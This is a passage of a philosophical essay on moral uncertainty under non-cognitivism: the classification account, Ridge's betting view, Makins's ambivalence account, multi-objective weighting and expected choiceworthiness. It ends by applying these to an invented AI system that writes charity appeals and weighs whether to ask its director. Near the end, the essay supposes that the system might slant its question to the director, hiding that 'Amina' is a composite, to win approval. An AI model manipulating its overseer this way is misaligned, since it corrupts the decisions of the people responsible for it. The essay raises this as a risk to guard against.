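Bykvist and Olson also object that it is unclear how a person's degree of confidence in a belief about their moral judgements could become the certitude of those judgements.

Ruokonen is not much troubled by the third and fourth steps. Doubts don't accompany every moral judgement either, and perhaps the belief about misrepresentation forms only when a person begins to doubt. The last step is a more serious problem, especially for quasi-realists, expressivists who try to justify ordinary moral talk, including remarks such as "I may be wrong about this". If non-cognitivism is true, the people who understand morality best could not say this sincerely.

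The problem largely remains even if few philosophers are completely convinced of non-cognitivism. Suppose someone is 0.4 confident that her standard on euthanasia misrepresents the moral facts. She then reads a persuasive book that never mentions euthanasia and becomes 0.95 confident that there are no such facts. Her confidence that her standard misrepresents them can now be at most 0.05, so on the projectivist account the book has removed nearly all her doubt about euthanasia. This looks as bad as letting a craving for ice cream affect moral certitude, which was one of the objections to Ridge.

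Eriksson and Francén's later wording suggests a way around some of this. They now write that a person with projectivist inclinations may have "a sense" that her standard doesn't match what is actually right, and that this can lower her confidence in her approval-regulating belief. The sense need not be a considered view about the nature of moral judgements, and it might persist even in someone who knows it is mistaken, as an optical illusion does. The doubt now lies in the approval-regulating belief, so certitude is located there, as it is in other cases.

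After her sessions with the psychologist, Mira may feel that well-being is not all that matters, but that gives her no reason to doubt that giving the flat to the family maximises well-being, or that it belongs with the acts she approves of. The feeling might still lower her confidence, as tiredness might, but she would then be making an error about the flat rather than raising a moral question. So Bykvist and Olson's original complaint applies again to the one kind of doubt that opacity could not explain.

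### What cognitivists keep

*Quasi-realism and normative certitude* lists the 2016 account among several attempts that critics have found inadequate. All the criticisms it cites are Bykvist and Olson's, and Eriksson and Francén's answer came later. The chapter on non-cognitivism by MacAskill and colleagues discusses Lenman, Ridge and Sepielli but not the classification account. It draws on Bykvist and Olson's 2009 and 2012 papers, which predate the account, so the omission is not a judgment on it.

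In a 2018 article, Björkholm discusses the objection that cognitivists have no agreed theory of degrees of belief. Smith had said that a person's certitude shows in how much they would bet on one outcome over another. Björkholm cites Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who argued in 2007 that this explains how to detect a degree of belief, but not what it is. Sven Danielsson had taken the difficulty of reducing moral certitude to betting as evidence for non-cognitivism. Bykvist and Olson replied that hardly anyone equates certitude with betting, and that imaginary bets are also of limited use for empirical convictions.

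Björkholm thinks that cognitivists still have two advantages. First, moral judgements have certitude, as beliefs do, and this is some evidence that moral judgements are beliefs. Non-cognitivists have to explain the resemblance, just as cognitivists have to explain why moral judgements move people to act. Second, cognitivists need only one theory of degrees of belief for moral and non-moral matters.

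She treats the 2016 proposal together with Lenman's and Ridge's, using a simplified model in which a person believes that an act has a certain property and approves of that property in general. Her example is a utilitarian who knows which property she approves of, so the model leaves out the opacity that the classification account depends on.

With opacity included, the account takes away much of both advantages. It needs only the ordinary theory of belief, and it explains why moral judgements resemble beliefs in this respect, since each moral judgement comes with a belief. But cognitivists can still explain how a person might understand her own standard perfectly well and doubt it without making a mistake, and the account cannot. Björkholm suggests that it may be best to count certitude as one of several belief-like features that together support cognitivism, and she does not treat even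 the general problem of certitude as refuting non-cognitivism by itself.

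## Later rival accounts, and the bearing on AI value specification

Since 2016, other non-cognitivists have instead explained moral uncertainty in terms of the bets a person would make, conflict among her desires, or the way she weighs several aims.

### Betting on right and wrong

Bykvist and Olson's objections led Ridge to abandon his 2007 account and propose a new one, published online in 2018 and in print in 2020. Ridge thinks Smith was wrong to look for certitude in the structure of a desire, because on many views certitude isn't part of the structure of a belief either. Someone's confidence that it will rain is a matter of what she would risk on its raining. Suppose Nora would pay up to £60 for a ticket that is worth £100 if the lie to Tom is wrong and nothing otherwise. She is then 0.6 confident that it is wrong, whatever kind of state her judgement is. Importance stays in the judgement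 itself, so it remains distinct from certitude.

It is hard to imagine who would pay out on Nora's ticket. Ridge answers that the stake can be anything a person cares about, and that what counts is how she would choose if she believed the payoff depended on the moral truth. A believer in karma who lies for profit is betting that lying isn't wrong. Someone with no such beliefs may just care about doing the right thing, which she puts at risk whenever she acts on a moral opinion. Ridge's view accounts for the doubt that defeated the classification account. Mira can be certain that giving the flat to the family meets her standard, know exactly what her standard is, and still refuse to bet much on the act being right.

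Ridge assumes that expressivists can already explain complex moral thoughts, such as "if lying is wrong, I'll suffer for it". Björkholm, Bykvist and Olson argued in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* that even if they can, his account faces severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid. Betting is also an unreliable guide to confidence. Lina Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that the chance to bet on something can change how likely it is. I may be nearly sure that I won't whistle in the next minute, but not if somebody offers me good odds on my whistling. Nora's case has a moral version of this problem, because to take the ticket seriously she might have to believe that something punishes wrongdoing, and that belief might change her view of lies.

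Ridge replies that cognitivists who explain confidence by betting have the same trouble. They do, but cognitivists needn't equate confidence with betting. Ridge thinks expressivists needn't either, since they can say that certitude is whatever underlying state produces the betting. They would then have to say what that state is, which is close to the question Smith asked in 2002. Ridge also concedes that his solution may not work if all belief is just confidence above some threshold, because expressivist theories describe settled moral judgements and work only if those judgements are more than high confidence.

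### Being torn

Makins rejects Smith's premise that desires vary only in strength and stability. Psychologists used to measure attitudes on a single scale, from strong dislike through indifference to strong liking. In 1972 K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative parts separately, which distinguishes people who feel nothing either way from people who feel strongly both ways. Makins calls the second condition ambivalence. A person is ambivalent when she has motivating reasons for two incompatible options, and she is more ambivalent the stronger and more evenly balanced those reasons are. On this view, moral doubt is ambivalence that comes from one's moral attitudes.

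Makins's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose during the war between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, whose other son had died. Makins thinks "torn" describes the student better than "uncertain". Ambivalence also affects motivation in the way doubt should. Studies of diet, smoking and drug use have found that people act less reliably on attitudes they are ambivalent about.

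Makins uses the example of the student to argue against any account on which moral doubt is uncertainty about one's own desires. The student knows that he wants both to stay and to go, but he is still in doubt. The argument doesn't quite apply to the classification account, because on that account the relevant belief is about the act. But its defenders have to say that the student is unsure which choice his standard condemns, and his doubt may not feel that way to him.

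People can be ambivalent without being uncertain, or the reverse, which is a problem for Makins's account. A woman who misses her best friend's wedding to drive an injured stranger to hospital may feel awful about the friend and have no doubt that she did right. Makins counts her as somewhat ambivalent, since her outweighed reasons still have some force. Someone else may have no idea whether it is wrong to step on ants and not much care. Her reasons on both sides are weak, so her ambivalence is low, and the account implies that she is nearly certain. Makins anticipates the objection that moral judgements might have ambivalence as well as certitude, and answers that a critic would have to show that the two need separating, which these cases seem to do.

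He also sets aside the case of someone who is 40% confident in one moral theory and 60% in another. He says that hardly anyone except a few moral philosophers thinks like that, and that those who do have misunderstood what moral judgements are. He may be right about most people, but engineers can build a system that works with such numbers.

### Several objectives at once

Robinson and Steele (2022), in *Moral uncertainty, noncognitivism, and the multi‐objective story*, start from the formal analogy between moral uncertainty and decisions with several objectives. A family choosing a house might score each one for price, daylight and distance from the school, multiply each score by how much that objective matters to them, and add up the results. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might likewise score each act by each theory, multiply each score by her confidence in that theory, and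 add up the results. Robinson and Steele argue that non-cognitivists can use this analogy to explain how the state we call moral uncertainty could be non-cognitive. A person who seems to be 0.6 confident in utilitarianism and 0.4 confident in an ethics of promises might instead have two moral aims with those weights.

The analogy explains much hesitation, but it doesn't clearly separate certitude from importance. If the family doubles every daylight score and halves the weight on daylight, the ranking of houses stays the same. Only the product of weight and score affects the choice, so the analogy has the same problem as multiplying certitude by importance. A cognitivist can't infer the two numbers from a choice either, but she can say what each one represents. The family also doesn't think daylight has a true weight that they may have got wrong, whereas people in moral doubt often think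 something like this.

Non-cognitivists also need to explain moral attitudes other than doubt. Shiller points out that people hope they did the right thing, or wish that paying a kidnapper's ransom were permissible. For a cognitivist these are ordinary hopes and wishes about moral matters. Shiller argued that the earlier replies by Ridge and Sepielli, designed for uncertainty, don't extend to them. Ambivalence doesn't seem to explain them either, because Nora may hope that she was right to lie to Tom, and being torn isn't a way of hoping. The classification account could say that she hopes the lie falls outside the class of acts she condemns. But Shiller also describes someone who thinks it wrong to favour her family over strangers and wishes it weren't, without wishing that favouring them had different non-moral features. She needn't be wishing for a different standard either.

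In *Noncognitivism, 'ought', and uncertainty*, Schwarz suggests a different order of work, in which non-cognitivists first develop a complete theory where people have degrees of belief in moral propositions, just as cognitivists describe them, and then explain how to interpret it in a world without moral facts. Schwarz asks whether anyone has tried this. This approach would suit designers of AI systems, who could adopt the first stage without waiting for philosophers to finish the second.

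### What a moral probability could mean

Value specification means stating or training the standards by which an AI system is to judge and choose actions. Whoever does it has to decide what the system should do when those standards leave it unsure. MacAskill and colleagues set out a prominent rule for people in that position, which is to choose the act with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

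EC(A) = P(T₁) × c₁(A) + P(T₂) × c₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × cₙ(A)

Here P(T₁) is the person's credence (degree of confidence) in moral theory T₁, and c₁(A) is how choiceworthy act A is according to T₁. In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who is 0.4 confident in an impartial theory and 0.6 confident in one that favours family. The impartial theory assigns a choiceworthiness of 1,000 to donating the money to a malaria charity and 10 to giving it to relatives. The family theory assigns 40 to the charity and 60 to the relatives. The charity's total is 400 + 24 = 424 and the relatives' is 4 + 36 = 40, so the rule favours the charity even though the winner thinks the family theory is more likely.

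The advice can depend on those scales. Multiplying both of the family theory's numbers by 50 doesn't change what the theory implies, but it changes the totals to 1,600 for the charity and 1,804 for the relatives, which reverses the advice. Makins calls this the scale problem. Some moral codes, such as the Ten Commandments, supply no numbers. A theory that the winner thinks almost certainly false can also determine the decision if it makes the stakes large enough. A credence of 0.001 in a view on which neglecting one's family is worse by a million would shift the comparison by 1,000 in the relatives' favor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats domination by improbable, high-stakes considerations as a problem for both consequentialists and their opponents.

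Makins proposes replacing the numbers each theory assigns to options with how much the person deciding would want each option if that theory were true. The new numbers all come from one person's desires, which already balance her moral concerns against her other interests. In an AI system, though, such desires would depend largely on training, so the developer would in effect be choosing how much each theory counts.

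The proposal leaves the credences unchanged, but non-cognitivism puts those credences in question. *Realism and Rationality*, a forum post about metaethics and decision-making, says that a committed anti-realist seemingly can't be normatively uncertain, since she thinks there are no normative facts to be uncertain about. It quotes Sepielli as accepting that, strictly speaking, non-cognitivism rules out such uncertainty. If so, the rule needs an input other than credences. The accounts disagree about what that input would be.

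| Account | What "0.3 likely to be wrong" would describe | What should change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitivism | A degree of belief that the act is wrong | Evidence and argument about morality |
| Classification account | A degree of belief that the act falls under a person's standard | Evidence about how that person sorts acts |
| Ridge | The odds at which someone would bet on the act's being wrong | Whatever should change those odds, including moral argument |
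| Makins | Being torn, with no exact number | A change in the reasons that move her |
| Robinson and Steele | The weight she gives to an aim the act would frustrate | A change in what she cares about |

Most published research on AI doesn't depend on this choice. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that asking an AI system to reason morally doesn't presuppose cognitivism, since non-cognitivists can make room for moral reasoning too. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) describes a planner that calculates the expected utility of an act such as stealing by weighting each possible outcome by its probability. These probabilities concern what will happen if the agent steals, so they represent derivative doubt, which everyone can explain. The meaning of a moral credence matters more to *Accounting for Context* (2026), which is about shaping moral credences for value alignment, because shaping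 a credence well requires knowing what would make it too high or too low.

No published work seems to apply the 2016 paper to AI, so this application is an inference. On the classification account, a moral credence concerns what a particular person's or group's standard covers. For an AI system, the natural choice is the standard of whichever person or group the developer wants it to follow. The system's uncertainty is then ordinary uncertainty about people, and nobody has to decide whether the system itself disapproves of anything. The scale problem is also smaller, since the numbers can be based on how strongly one person disapproves of different things. It returns if the system serves several people, because someone then has to compare the strength of their disapproval.

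### When to ask

An invented case shows the difference this makes. An AI system writes appeals for a children's charity and has been instructed not to mislead donors wrongfully. It has drafted a letter about "Amina, aged seven", whose story combines those of four real children. The system knows what the letter says and how donors will read it, but it doesn't know whether a letter like this counts as wrong. It assigns a probability of 0.3 that it does. Sending the letter brings a gain of 2, and a loss of 10 if it counts as wrong. Not sending it is worth 0.

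Sending the letter has an expected value of 2 − (0.3 × 10) = −1, so a system that maximises expected value holds it back. Other rules can give different results. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning in language models, uses a prompt that lists several ways of handling moral uncertainty. One is to give each moral theory some credibility and choose the most probable answer. A system following this rule would send the letter, since it is probably fine. Another is to choose the option with the least harmful outcome. A system following that rule would hold the letter back, however small the risk.

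The system can also ask the charity's director, which uses 0.5 worth of her time. Suppose her standard does settle the case, though she has never put it into words, and she can report the verdict correctly. There is a 0.7 chance that she will approve the letter, which then brings in 2. Otherwise, the system holds it back and loses nothing more. Asking first is worth (0.7 × 2) − 0.5 = 0.9, which is more than sending the letter without asking or not sending it at all.

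Conceptual opacity makes that figure too optimistic. If the director often can't tell what her own standard implies, her answer is only evidence of it. If she is right four times in five, whether the letter is harmless or wrongful, the system will send a harmless letter with probability 0.56 and a wrongful one with probability 0.06. A wrongful letter has a net value of 2 − 10 = −8, so asking is worth (0.56 × 2) − (0.06 × 8) − 0.5 = 0.14. Asking is still the best option, but only narrowly. Having her sort a dozen similar letters might be worth more, because it would reveal more of her standard than one quick verdict.

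If the concept is indeterminate here, the director has no answer to find. If she reports this honestly, the system holds the letter back, as it would have done without asking, and the charity is 0.5 worse off. So the system also needs a rough estimate of how likely the standard is to settle the case. If that probability is q and the director is perfectly reliable, asking is worth 1.4q − 0.5, which is positive only if q is above about 0.36.

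More probably, the director will simply decide. If everyone accepts that her ruling settles whether such letters are wrong, and the system thinks she is 0.7 likely to allow them, asking is worth 0.9 again, but the 0.7 is now a forecast of her decision. The difference matters if the system does better when she says yes, because it could slant the question by mentioning how much money the letter would raise and leaving out that Amina doesn't exist. If her standard already settled the case, a slanted question would produce a wrong report, which someone could catch by comparing it with her verdicts on similar letters. But there is no correct verdict to compare it with when nothing settles the case beforehand, so the charity would have to protect the decision in other ways, such as having someone else put the case against the letter and holding the director to her ruling next time.

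Finally, suppose the director's standard clearly allows the letter and everybody knows it. A donor might still say that charities have always been wrong to write like this. If the system's moral credences concern only what the director's standard covers, it has no moral uncertainty left about the letter. A cognitivist developer could have the system give some probability to the donor being right, while a non-cognitivist could have it treat the director's present standard as provisional, because she may come to agree with the donor and would want the system to follow her if she did.
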